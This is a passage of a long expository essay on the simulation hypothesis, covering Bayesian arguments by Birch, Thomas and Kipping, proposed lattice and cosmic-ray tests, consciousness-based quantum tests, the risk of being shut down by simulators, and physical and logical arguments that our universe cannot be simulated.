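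Birch illustrates the difficulty by changing the DNA example. You hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but you also know that only people without it are reliably told the true figure. Birch doubts that you should still be at least 60% confident that you carry it.

The answer depends on how often carriers hear that figure. Suppose the true fraction is equally likely to be 60% or 10%. If carriers are always told 60%, your probability of being one is 64% once you hear it. If they hear 60% only one time in ten, it is 15%. So Bostrom's argument holds if simulated people usually live in a world where powerful computers seem possible, but not if such worlds are rare among simulations. Simulators who recreate their own history would presumably copy their own physics, but Birch sees no reason to suppose that simulators in general would avoid misleading the people they simulate.

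A defender might add that a simulated computer can't outperform the machine it runs on, so the computers we see set a minimum for those in base reality. Birch replies that simulators could make hugely powerful computers appear to exist by simulating only a single observer's experiences, without running any such machine.

### Starting from the assumption that we are not simulated

Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, avoids Birch's problem by using our evidence about computers only on the assumption that we are not simulated. On that assumption, the evidence is about base reality, and we can ask how many simulated people like us our descendants are likely to create.

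In Thomas's example, if we are not simulated, there is a 90% chance that there are no simulated people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that if you have no other relevant evidence, the odds that you are simulated are at least 10 to 1.

To see why, we can give a weight of 1 to the possibility that there are many simulations and you are not in one. The possibility that there are no simulations then has a weight of 9, because 90% is nine times 10%. The possibility that there are many and you are in one has a weight of 100, because each unsimulated person has 100 simulated counterparts. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

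This result is much stronger than Bostrom's. He gives the simulation hypothesis about the same probability as the claim that most people are simulated. On Thomas's argument, it can be very probable that we are simulated even if, assuming we are not, our descendants will almost certainly never run a simulation. A one-in-a-million chance that they create a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one is enough to make the odds 1,000 to 1 that we are simulated.

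Thomas counts only people on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth, but acknowledges that other things we know could change the count. Our universe is more than 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless, and few simulators would bother to create all that empty space. If we count only people who really live in such a universe, there may not be many simulated ones. If we count everyone to whom the universe looks that way, an externalist will object that we have left out evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that if most people to whom the universe looks that way are simulated, we may not know that it is as empty as it looks.

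### Kipping's even odds

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, Kipping (2020) reaches a lower figure. Kipping combines extinction and abstention into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants. The alternative is that a base civilization runs them, and that some of the simulated civilizations run their own. Kipping gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. Our existence as thinking beings is certain under both, so it does not change the odds.

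If nobody runs simulations, we are in base reality. If there are N simulated realities, we have one chance in N + 1 of being in base reality. Averaging over the two hypotheses gives

P(base reality) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

With 1,000 simulations, the probability that we are simulated is 49.95%. This probability approaches one half as the number of simulations grows but never reaches it. Kipping also takes into account that we have not produced such simulations ourselves, but this barely changes the result.

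The figure comes almost entirely from the priors. If the prior probability that someone runs simulations were 10%, the figure would be just under 10%. Kipping remarks that one half may be too generous, because the hypothesis that someone runs simulations is far more complex. Assigning equal priors to Bostrom's three propositions would give about a third. Bostrom's indifference principle doesn't settle how to divide the possibilities, since it applies to people and not to hypotheses.

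Thomas's method gives a very different answer from similar numbers. Suppose that, if we are unsimulated, there is a 50% chance that our descendants will run 1,000 simulations of people like us. The expected ratio is 500, so the probability that we are simulated is at least 99.8%. The answers differ because Kipping applies the 50% before asking whether we are simulated, while Thomas applies it after supposing that we are not.

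Thomas's choice fits ordinary forecasts of technology, which assume that the world is not simulated. Kipping's choice has the odd consequence that, if we learned we were in base reality, the probability that anyone would ever run the 1,000 simulations would fall from 50% to 0.1%, even though we would have learned nothing about our descendants' computers or wishes.

The two approaches also differ on what we should conclude if we ran such simulations ourselves. Bostrom and Kipping both think we should then be nearly certain that we are simulated. Thomas replies that running them need not raise the odds that we are simulated, because most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations of their own. Suppose a base civilization creates 100 worlds, each of these creates 100 more, and the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, all but one are simulated, but only 101 contain simulations. If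 every world has the same population, someone who finds that their world contains simulations should lower the odds of being simulated from 10,100:1 to 100:1. Someone who started from Kipping's even odds would raise them.

Thomas's method has its own weakness because its answer depends on very small probabilities that are hard to estimate. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one gives an expected ratio of 1,000 to 1. If the chance is one in a trillion, the ratio falls to 1 to 1,000, and the argument gives us almost no reason to think we are simulated.

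## A universe computed on a lattice and the search for its traces

Any estimate of the number of simulated people depends on guesses about civilizations nobody has seen. Some physicists have instead tried to work out what traces a simulation would leave in our world. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) supposed that simulators compute our universe as physicists now compute nuclear forces, on a grid of points called a lattice. The paper, published in a journal in 2014, describes observations that would differ from the predictions of ordinary physics.

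### Computing nuclear forces on a grid

The strong force binds quarks into protons and neutrons and holds atomic nuclei together. Inside a nucleus it is too strong for the approximations that work for electromagnetism, so physicists calculate its effects numerically. They replace continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid, placing the quark fields at the points and the force field on the links between neighbouring points. A computer generates many random configurations of these fields, with probabilities given by the theory, and averages over them to find quantities such as the mass of the proton. Physicists then repeat the calculation with the points closer together and extrapolate to a spacing of zero.

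These grids are tiny. One programme used boxes up to 4.9 femtometres wide with points about 0.1 femtometres apart, or about 50 points along each side. A femtometre is 10^−15 metres, and a proton is about 1.7 femtometres across. The computation needed grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the box and b is the spacing, so doubling the width multiplies it by 32 and halving the spacing multiplies it by 64.

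Beane and colleagues extrapolated the growth of these calculations and concluded that, if it continues, physicists will eventually be able to simulate volumes the size of a cell and then of a person. They asked what people inside such a simulation would notice. They assumed that the simulators use a cubic grid and the method that needs the least computation, without the corrections that physicists have developed to reduce a grid's errors. They also had to assume that the simulators can put gravity and the weak nuclear force on a grid, although nobody could do either in 2012.

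### Why energy depends on direction

The main effect already appears for a simple wave on a row of points a distance b apart. In continuous space, the height of such a wave accelerates at c² times its curvature, where c is the speed of light. A program can estimate the curvature at point n by comparing the height there, φₙ, with the heights at the two neighbouring points:

acceleration of φₙ = (c²/b²)(φₙ₊₁ + φₙ₋₁ − 2φₙ)

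For a wave with wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength, the two neighbouring heights add up to 2cos(kb)φₙ. If the wave oscillates with angular frequency ω, its acceleration is −ω²φₙ. Putting these together gives

ω² = (2c²/b²)(1 − cos kb) = (4c²/b²) sin²(kb/2)

In quantum theory a particle's energy is E = ħω and its momentum is p = ħk. In three dimensions the program adds the curvatures along the three axes of the grid, so

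E = (2ħc/b) √[sin²(bpₓ/2ħ) + sin²(bp_y/2ħ) + sin²(bp_z/2ħ)]

When the wavelength is much longer than the spacing, this reduces to E = pc, the usual law for light, in every direction. At shorter wavelengths, the energy also depends on the direction of motion. At a momentum of ħ/b, which corresponds to a wavelength of about six spacings, a particle moving along an axis has 4.1% less energy than pc. A particle moving along the diagonal between opposite corners of a cube has only 1.4% less, because its momentum has three smaller components and the grid approximation is more accurate for each of them. At a tenth of this momentum, both errors are about a hundred times smaller.

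Momentum also has a maximum. The shortest wave the grid can represent has a wavelength of 2b, with neighbouring points alternately up and down. A shorter wave would have the same heights at the grid points as some longer one, so the program could not distinguish them. Momentum along an axis therefore cannot exceed πħ/b, where the energy is 2ħc/b. Along the diagonal, all three components can reach πħ/b at once, giving an energy of 3.46ħc/b. This fits a statement by the University of Washington, where the work was done, that the highest-energy cosmic rays would travel diagonally and not along the edges of the lattice. Beane and colleagues also divide time into steps and use a different formula for matter particles, which changes the figures, but energy still depends on direction.

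A grid would also define a state of absolute rest, which Newton's laws leave undefined. The pattern of energies would be exactly cubic only for someone at rest relative to the grid, so a sufficiently precise experiment could measure our velocity through the grid.

### The limit from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that reach us from space. The most energetic carry about 10^20 electronvolts, more than ten million times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider. If we live on a grid, the maximum particle energy it allows must be at least that high.

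Physicists predicted in 1966 that cosmic rays would become much rarer above about 6 × 10^19 electronvolts. (Beane and colleagues print a figure ten times higher.) A proton above this energy can collide with a photon of the cosmic background radiation and briefly turn into a heavier particle, losing energy in the process. Observatories have recorded a decline at around this point. A grid could also cause a decline, because it would limit how much energy a particle can have.

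In either case, the grid has to allow energies of roughly 10^20 electronvolts, or 10^11 GeV (billion electronvolts). A grid with spacing b has a maximum energy of roughly ħc/b, where ħc is 0.197 GeV times a femtometre. The spacing can therefore be at most about 0.197/10^11, or 2 × 10^−12 femtometres, which would put nearly a trillion points across a proton. This limit is rough, partly because it treats the proton as an elementary particle, although it consists of quarks and gluons that share its momentum.

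Beane and colleagues also pointed out that the kind of grid that needs the least computation would make the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, slightly more magnetic. In 2012 the measured value was slightly higher than predicted, and a spacing of about 5 × 10^−9 femtometres would have explained the difference. But a grid that coarse would also have made two ways of measuring the strength of electromagnetism disagree. The two measurements agreed closely enough to limit the spacing to about a tenth of that, so the grid could not explain the muon's extra magnetism.

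### The directions of cosmic rays

If the grid itself caused the decline in cosmic rays, the most energetic ones would arrive in a strongly cubic pattern. With a much finer grid, collisions with background photons would keep protons below the energies at which the pattern was obvious. A faint pattern would remain, because the photon energy needed for a collision would be slightly higher for protons moving along an axis than along a diagonal.

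The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has recorded nearly 50,000 cosmic rays with energies above 8 × 10^18 electronvolts. Bianciotto (2025), in *Large-scale anisotropies of ultra-high-energy cosmic rays*, reports that more of them come from one side of the sky than from the other, with a statistical significance of 6.8 standard deviations. The excess is centred 115 degrees from the centre of our galaxy, which suggests that the sources lie outside the galaxy.

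A cubic grid could not produce this pattern, because a cube looks the same from opposite sides. Physicists describe patterns on the sky as sums of components called multipoles, numbered from coarse to fine. The one-sided excess is multipole 1, and the coarsest component that a cubic pattern can contain is multipole 4. *Large-scale cosmic ray anisotropies with 19 years of data* (2024) examined the first 20 multipoles in four ranges of energy. Multipole 4 was not significant in any range. Apart from the one-sided excess, only multipoles 8 and 17 stood out, each in one range. Among 80 measurements, chance would produce a result as strong as the one for multipole 8 26.5% of the time, and one as strong as that for multipole 17 3.3% of the time. Multipole 17 could not come from a cubic grid, because odd-numbered multipoles differ between opposite sides of the sky.

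Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for anisotropies at different angular scales in the arrival directions*, found signs of a further excess above 3.2 × 10^19 electronvolts, around the constellation Centaurus. A cubic grid that produced one such patch would produce at least five others, arranged like the faces of a cube. Ordinary astrophysics seems enough to explain the large-scale pattern. *What can be learnt from UHECR anisotropies observations Paper III* (2026) compared four models of cosmic-ray sources with the Auger data and found all four compatible.

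These studies searched for the sources of cosmic rays, not for a grid, and would miss a faint pattern. Magnetic fields bend cosmic rays on their way to us, and Urban (2025) notes in *New full-sky studies* that no single observatory can cover the whole sky.

### Why neither result would settle the question

The absence of a cubic pattern counts against a simulation on a coarse cubic grid, but a defender of the simulation hypothesis can blame the assumptions about the grid instead, which is an example of Duhem's problem. The simplest change is to assume a smaller spacing. Dividing the spacing by ten makes the differences between directions a hundred times smaller at any given energy, so no experiment could rule out every spacing.

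The simulators could also keep the same spacing and use a better method. In the wave example, the program estimated the curvature from the two nearest points, and a standard improvement also uses the next two. For a particle with momentum ħ/b moving along an axis, this reduces the error in energy from 4.1% to 0.5%. At a tenth of that momentum, it reduces the error from 0.04% to less than 0.0001%. Beane and colleagues acknowledge that physicists already use improved methods routinely, and that only the earliest simulations of a universe would be likely to lack them. Even an improved grid has a maximum energy, so some limit on its spacing would remain.

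Bostrom doubts that simulators would use a grid. At the largest spacing that cosmic-ray observations allow, a cubic metre would contain about 10^80 points. He calls a uniform grid covering the observable universe "wildly computationally profligate". He expects simulators instead to use something like generative AI to produce plausible impressions from a crude model of each person's surroundings.

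A null result therefore has little effect on the probability that we live in a simulation. Suppose this probability is 20%, and one simulation in a thousand uses a grid we would have noticed by now. Finding no trace lowers the probability only to 19.98%.

A cubic pattern would not be conclusive either, because unsimulated space might be grainy too, as Davoudi says in an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Could we detect it if we are living in a simulation?*. It could still be strong evidence. If one in 1,000 simulations had such a grid but only one in 100,000 unsimulated worlds did, finding the pattern would multiply the odds of a simulation by 100 and raise its probability from 20% to 96%. If such grids were equally common in both, the probability would stay at 20%.

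Physicists have reason to think a natural cubic grid is unlikely, because it would conflict with the symmetries of relativity. Without a simulator, many quantities would have to be delicately adjusted to keep that conflict too small for existing experiments to detect. I think a cubic pattern would therefore be stronger evidence for a simulator than graininess alone, though nobody knows how much stronger.

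### Detail produced only when someone looks

In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) propose tests for a partial simulation. They assume the computer saves computation by producing detail only when information becomes available to a conscious observer, not when an instrument detects something. They apply this to the two-slit experiment, in which the bands on the screen disappear if a detector registers which slit each particle passes through.

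Campbell and colleagues' simplest test is to leave the detectors on but record nothing from them. They predict that the interference bands will return, because nobody can find out which slit each particle used. Standard quantum mechanics predicts no bands, because the particles have still interacted with the detectors.

In another test, the experimenter saves the slit data on one USB drive and the screen data on another, and repeats this for many pairs of drives. Before anyone looks at the results, the experimenter destroys half of the slit-data drives, chosen at random. Campbell and colleagues predict that the screen data will show bands only where the matching slit data no longer exist. According to standard quantum mechanics, destroying a drive afterwards does not affect the screen data.

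A reply in the forum thread *Variations of the Double Slit?* argues that everyday life already tests whether interaction without an observer is enough to stop objects behaving like waves, since objects constantly interact with their surroundings and we don't see them behave that way. A press release from Campbell's group on PRLog, *New quantum experiments to test simulation hypothesis and its connection to consciousness* (2024), announced that teams at California State Polytechnic University in Pomona and an unnamed Canadian university were carrying out the first of five experiments. Neither team appears to have published a result by December 2026.

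If the bands did return, physicists would have to revise quantum mechanics, but they would not have to accept a simulator. John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner had already suggested that consciousness makes the wave function collapse, and their theory involves no computer. The result would not support Bostrom's version of the simulation hypothesis either, because in that version the computer produces consciousness, whereas Campbell holds that consciousness exists independently of the simulation. If the bands did not return, that would not rule out a simulation, because the simulators might be computing what quantum mechanics predicts for the detectors.

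### Whether looking is dangerous

Greene (2020), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that we should not run such tests, because a successful one might cause the simulators to end our world. For example, historians might simulate the early twentieth century many times with different starting conditions to find out what caused the First World War. If the people in one of these simulations discovered that they were simulated, their history might develop in ways that the historians' own never could, and it would no longer be useful for the research. Programmers today usually stop a program that goes wrong and restart it, and Greene thinks simulators might do the same.

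Greene compares these tests to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. You learn little if the gun doesn't fire, and you die if it does. Similarly, finding no trace of a simulation hardly shows that we are not in one, so a test's value has to come mainly from finding a trace, which is the dangerous result.

Let q be the chance that a test reveals a simulation, V the value of knowing, t the chance that the simulators then end the simulation, and D how bad that would be. If a null result has no value, the expected value of the test is q(V − tD). A small q does not make the test worthwhile, because it reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same proportion. If D is a million times V, the test is worthwhile only if t is less than one in a million.

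People often tell Greene that this is a version of Pascal's Wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. Greene replies that his argument uses only finite values and ordinary probabilities. It therefore depends on estimates of t and D, and on the assumption that a null result is worthless. That assumption may hold for an experiment with no other purpose, but the Auger Observatory would be worth running even if nobody had thought of simulations. If q is small enough, the benefits of ordinary astronomy outweigh the risk.

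Greene also claims that an abnormal observation would prove that we are simulated, because it would be either a true observation of a simulated world or an illusion created by the program. This leaves out the possibility Davoudi mentions, that the observation is true and space is grainy but not simulated.

The discovery also might not change history enough to spoil the research. Greene accepts Chalmers's view that our ordinary beliefs would still be true. People would still have jobs, wars and illnesses to deal with, and many already believe that someone created the world. Scientists in an unsimulated world might also wrongly convince everyone that their world was simulated, so researchers might want to know what would happen next.

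Thinking about the simulation hypothesis is much less risky than testing it, because people in unsimulated worlds think about it too. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) suggests that every civilization probably considers the idea at some stage, so simulators could hardly panic whenever a simulation did so. Greene and Bostrom agree that philosophical arguments are safe for this reason.

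Bostrom shares Greene's view that we should probably not run a test that could give clear evidence either way. But he thinks such a test would be hard to design, because simulators could alter our instrument readings or the files that store them. The possibility of such tampering also weakens Greene's argument. Greene thinks that large interventions would make a simulation useless for research, but changing a few cosmic-ray records would disturb its history much less than letting the inhabitants find out, and would spare the simulators from starting again. The simulators with the most to lose from discovery would then also be the most likely to hide the evidence, so a null result would be the weakest evidence against the existence of simulators of this kind.

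## Arguments that our universe cannot be a simulation

Several physicists have tried to prove that nobody could simulate our universe. Such a proof would not depend on finding traces of a simulation, which simulators could hide if they can alter our records. The most detailed attempt concerns the energy a computer would need.

### What it costs to erase information

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the principle that information always has a physical form. When a computer resets a bit to zero, two possible states become one, so the computer's entropy falls. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, which means that the computer has to give off heat. The minimum energy for each bit is

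k_B T ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the computer gives off the heat. Vazza generously assumes that the simulators' computer is as cold as the cosmic background radiation, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Each bit then requires about 2.6 × 10^−23 joules.

For the number of bits, Vazza uses a limit named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

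I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits. Multiplying this by the cost of a bit and dividing by E gives 2πk_BTR/(ħc), the ratio of the energy needed to encode an object to the energy the object contains. E cancels, so the ratio depends only on size and temperature. (Vazza prints it as depending on mass, which seems to be a slip.) At 2.7 degrees, the ratio passes 1 for anything more than about a quarter of a millimetre across.

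### From the visible universe to a coarse Earth

A simulation of the visible universe down to the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, which physicists usually take as the smallest meaningful distance, would have to encode up to 3.5 × 10^124 bits. Encoding them would take 8.9 × 10^101 joules, about 3 × 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe. Vazza concludes that nobody in a universe like ours could even begin such a simulation.

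The Earth alone, at the same resolution, could hold 9.8 × 10^74 bits. Encoding them would take 2.6 × 10^52 joules, roughly the energy needed to pull the Milky Way apart, and the computer would need about as much again for every step of the program. By comparison, Vazza cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that a realistic Jupiter-sized computer could store about 10^47 bits.

Simulators might save computation by including only the details that experiments can reach. A particle's wavelength is hc/E, so particles with more energy probe smaller distances. Cosmic rays have the highest energies, but they break up in the atmosphere, so a simulator could still model the inside of the Earth much more coarsely. But neutrinos pass through the whole planet. The most energetic neutrino detected so far had about 10^17 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10^−23 metres, so Vazza argues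 that a simulation would need this resolution throughout the Earth.

Bekenstein's limit depends on the number of Planck-sized patches that fit on a region's surface. Vazza therefore reduces the Earth's total to 1.65 × 10^51 bits by multiplying it by the square of the ratio of the Planck length to the neutrino's wavelength. Encoding these bits takes only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, and Vazza grants that an advanced civilization might manage it.

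The difficulty is that the simulation would run very slowly. Light crosses 1.2 × 10^−23 metres in 4.1 × 10^−32 seconds, so the program needs about 2.4 × 10^31 steps for each simulated second. Vazza assumes the simulators use a black hole, the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, which could perform at most 5.6 × 10^17 operations per second on each bit. Even if each step took only one operation per bit, a simulated second would take 4.2 × 10^13 seconds, or about 1.3 million years. (The paper gives ten times as many years, but its number of seconds is right.) A black hole that started the simulation at the Big Bang would have simulated about three hours by now.

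The inhabitants would not notice the delay. Vazza says that such a slow simulation would be implausible "for any purpose", but that is a judgment about what simulators want, not a law of physics. The delay also depends heavily on the length of each time step. If the program could use steps of 10^−20 seconds, about the shortest time anyone has measured in a laboratory, a simulated second would take between a minute and a few hours to compute.

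A more basic problem is that a proof of impossibility must use the minimum number of bits a simulator could manage with, while Bekenstein's limit is the maximum a region can hold. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, so 10^75 bits is 10^25 bits per atom. The limit is this high because it covers every way of packing that much energy into that much space, and hardly any of these would look like a planet.

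Vazza accepts that a simulation might need fewer bits than the paper estimates. Vazza found earlier that roughly 10^17 bits could describe how the network of galaxies in the visible universe develops on large scales. Vazza thinks an error-free simulation of every scale would need vastly more, and that the paper's totals cannot be too high by many powers of ten. The paper doesn't prove this, though it may be true.

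A simpler argument supports the conclusion about the whole universe. A computer that is only part of a finite universe has fewer possible states than the whole, so it cannot represent every state the whole could be in. Chalmers similarly doubted that a finite universe could simulate a full copy of itself.

### Simulators with other constants

All these figures use the constants of our physics. Vazza also asked what a universe would have to be like for its inhabitants to simulate the coarse Earth. He used a computer to generate a million imaginary universes with random values for six constants, including the speed of light, the strength of gravity and Planck's constant. In the published version of the paper, each constant could vary over 20 powers of ten. A universe passed if its inhabitants could run the simulation in real time or faster, using the equivalent of one gigawatt, about the output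 of a nuclear reactor.

Some universes passed, although their constants differed from ours by many powers of ten. Vazza doesn't claim that anything could live in them. Vazza thinks we can't use physics to learn anything about universes with entirely different laws. If the characters in the video game *Pac-Man* were conscious, they would probably measure energy in "Power Pellets", and they would have no reason to suspect that gravity or a third dimension existed.

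Vazza claims to have ruled out what Vazza calls the "Matrix" scenario, in which the simulators' universe has the same physics as ours. The claim is therefore narrower than the one in the paper's subtitle, that it is "(nearly) impossible that we live in a simulation".

### Whether experiments drive the cost back up

Bostrom doesn't think simulators would need to compute a whole planet. In the FAQ, he names Vazza and says that critiques that assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point". The simulators could read the inhabitants' brains, for instance to predict where someone was about to look, and prepare only what that person would see. He also points out that a dreaming brain produces surroundings convincing enough to fool someone who has been awake many times before.

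Vazza estimates that simulating one second of a coarse model of Earth would take about 4 × 10^82 operations, while Bostrom's upper estimate for simulating the whole mental history of humanity is 10^36.

Vazza's paper already answers this reply. Vazza grants that physics sets no obvious limit on simulating one person's brain that hallucinates everything else. But people who share a world need a consistent model of it, and Vazza argues that once they do physics experiments, this model soon becomes as demanding as the simulated planet.

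In 2026 the same journal published a critical response, Edge and Brown's *Commentary: Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. They summarise their case in a blog post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They accept that Vazza's calculations are probably correct, but say that Bostrom's hypothesis requires simulators to produce experiences, not physics. They also say that Vazza merely asserts that shared experience increases the resources needed. They argue that people's observations have to agree with each other, but nothing needs to happen inside the Earth while nobody is probing it.

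Vazza's own example supports them. A neutrino observatory records flashes of light from the particles that a neutrino produces when it hits something. Physicists already simulate such flashes on ordinary computers to prepare for real ones, without computing the rest of the planet. A simulator could likewise pick a plausible energy and direction for a neutrino, generate the flashes and ignore the neutrinos that nobody detects. So the detection of one very energetic neutrino doesn't require a simulator to compute the whole Earth at that resolution.

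Vazza's argument is stronger for experiments whose results people can check independently. Suppose a quantum computer factors a large number that nobody has factored before. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors together, so the simulators have to find the real factors. They must do as much computation as the problem requires, and that amount grows as the inhabitants build more powerful machines. But they still only have to do some difficult calculations, not simulate every atom in the planet. Bostrom suggests that simulators could also stop a civilization that began to use too much computing power.

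Edge and Brown suggest that experience may take very little computation to simulate, citing an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that people process only about 10 bits per second. But this figure measures the information people use in perceiving and acting, and excludes the work the brain does to select it. Bostrom's lowest estimate for a brain is 10^14 operations per second. Nobody has calculated how much computation it would take to keep a partial simulation consistent for billions of people who do science, so Bostrom's side has not proved that simulators would have enough computing power either.

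Vazza (2026) replied on the social network Mastodon to the commentary, standing by the result and saying that the paper tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test. Vazza again accepted that the paper doesn't cover a simulation of one person's experience or simulators in an entirely different universe. The calculation is an argument against exact simulations run in universes like ours, and Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on such simulations.

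### Gödel's theorem and the laws of physics

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) argues that no computer of any size could simulate our universe. The argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. For each such system, Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved the statement, the statement would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove the statement, which means the statement is true.

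The argument of Faizal and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. A complete theory of physics that a computer could use would consist of a finite set of axioms and mechanical rules. Space and time would follow from them.
2. The theory would be consistent and would include arithmetic, so some true statements in its language would have no proof.
3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
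4. Nature contains these facts, so it must include something that no algorithm can produce.
5. A simulation is an algorithm, so our universe is not a simulation.

They call the additional element a truth predicate. It identifies true statements that cannot be derived from the rules, and they suggest that it is "actualized in nature", as curved geometry is in general relativity.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that Gödel's theorem limits what we can know about a system, not what the system can do. Redden uses the analogy of Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. No general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether all the cells will eventually die. Yet any laptop can run the game, because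 at each step it only has to count each cell's live neighbours.

The same reply applies to the examples Faizal and colleagues take from physics. One is the result that no algorithm can determine, for every material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. That result concerns materials of unlimited size. A simulator computes a finite piece of material for a finite time and never has to answer the general question.

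The argument therefore fails between its second and fourth steps. A program can store the state of a black hole in its memory and update it without proving any theorem about it. Faizal and colleagues also appeal to a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, which shows that a formal system cannot prove that any particular string of digits has a complexity above a certain level. They take it to imply that no statement above a certain level of complexity can be proved or disproved. But a system can easily prove that a number equals itself, however complex the number is.

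Faizal and colleagues also draw on the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human minds do something no algorithm can, because human mathematicians can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. If this were right, a computer could not simulate our thinking. The usual objection is that we can see the statement is true only if we know that the formal system is consistent. If our own reasoning followed an algorithm, that algorithm might be far too complicated for us to know that it is consistent.

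A. K. Khan criticised the argument in the Journal of Holography Applications in Physics, and Faizal and colleagues (2026) published a reply there.

Redden accepts that it would make a difference if we discovered that the laws of nature relied on hypercomputation, meaning processes that solve problems no ordinary computer can solve. An ordinary computer could not simulate such laws exactly. But nobody has found such a process, and even if someone did, base reality might contain computers that use it too.

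### A universe that simulates itself

Whether a computer can simulate a universe depends on whether an algorithm can work out each state of that universe from its starting state. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that one universe can simulate another if the first can contain a computer capable of running any program and an algorithm can compute how the second changes. The two universes don't need to have the same laws.

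A universe could meet both conditions, so it should be able to simulate itself. This seems impossible, because its computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. If this endless regress were a contradiction, no universe could contain a simulation of itself that included the computer.

Wolpert proves that a computer can simulate the universe that contains it without contradiction, provided that it can keep adding memory and that it finishes calculating each moment after that moment has passed. Suppose, as a simplified example, that it takes ten seconds to simulate one second. After 1,000 seconds, the computer has worked out the state of the universe at 100 seconds. At 100 seconds, the computer had simulated only the first 10 seconds, and the computer inside that simulation had simulated only the first second. Each simulation covers less time than the one containing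 it, so the series soon ends if time comes in discrete steps, as Wolpert assumes.

The computer also needs a program that takes account of its own instructions. Wolpert uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can use a complete description of itself. So for any future time, some program eventually stops and gives the state of the whole universe at that time, including the state of the computer while it was still working.

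This doesn't contradict the argument about a finite universe, because such a universe can't contain a computer with unlimited memory. Wolpert also assumes that the universe outside the computer has a finite number of states and changes deterministically. He doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions. His result removes a logical objection but doesn't affect Vazza's physical one.

If a universe simulated itself, there would be two identical instances of everyone in it. Wolpert thinks it would be meaningless to ask which one was really us. In a later version, *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), Wolpert describes both as equally real.

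Wolpert also considers a simulation whose program is encrypted, so that only someone with the key could understand the result. If we lived in one, a person in base reality could inspect the computer and still not find out that it was running our world.

### Electrons that defeat one method

In 2017, news outlets announced that scientists had proved we are not living in a simulation. The research they were reporting, Ringel and Kovrizhin's *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem* (2017), was about quantum Monte Carlo, a method for calculating the behaviour of quantum systems. Like the grid calculations of nuclear forces, it averages over random configurations weighted by probability.

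Probabilities cannot be negative, but in some quantum systems the quantities that should serve as probabilities are positive for some configurations and negative for others, and they almost cancel. If the remainder is a millionth of the total, the computer needs about 10^12 samples before the random error is as small as the answer, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. If doubling the number of particles reduces the remainder to a millionth of a millionth, the computer needs about 10^24 samples. Physicists call this the sign problem.

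Physicists can sometimes avoid the sign problem by describing the system differently. Ringel and Kovrizhin argued that this is impossible for certain systems related to the quantum Hall effect, which occurs when electrons confined to a thin layer are exposed to a strong magnetic field. They did not rule out other methods.

Many accounts of the result added that a computer would need more atoms than the universe contains just to store the state of a few hundred electrons. This is true of the most direct way of storing a quantum state. Even if each particle has only two basic states, fully describing 300 particles takes 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) numbers, and the visible universe has about 10^80 atoms.

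Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers. Such a machine could hold the state of those 300 particles in 300 quantum bits.

### What we can know about base reality

Each of these refutations depends on a premise about base reality, which we have never observed if we are simulated. Vazza's figures apply if the simulators' universe has the same constants as ours. The headlines about electrons relied on the simulators having only classical computers. Even if the other steps in the argument from Gödel were sound, it would still need the premise that the simulators lack hypercomputers. If we are not simulated, our physics describes base reality, but there are no simulators for it to constrain. If we are simulated, base reality must contain a machine able to run our simulation, but this tells us little about the laws of base reality.

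Wolpert points out that we cannot allow for this ignorance by treating every possible base reality in the paper as equally probable, because there are infinitely many universes that an algorithm can compute. Their probabilities must add up to one, but equal probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity otherwise. Any estimate therefore has to favour some kinds of base reality over others, and we have no observations of base reality to guide the choice.

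Defenders of a perfect simulation can always answer Vazza by giving the simulators different physics, but this makes it more surprising that they chose to simulate ours. Our physics would be an unsurprising choice for simulators copying their own world. If nobody can compute a world like ours exactly from inside a universe like ours, simulators who do compute ours exactly have not copied their own laws. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible patterns of experience, replacing the simulators who copy their own laws with ones who choose at random would raise the penalty for matching our experience from a factor of about 5 to 90.

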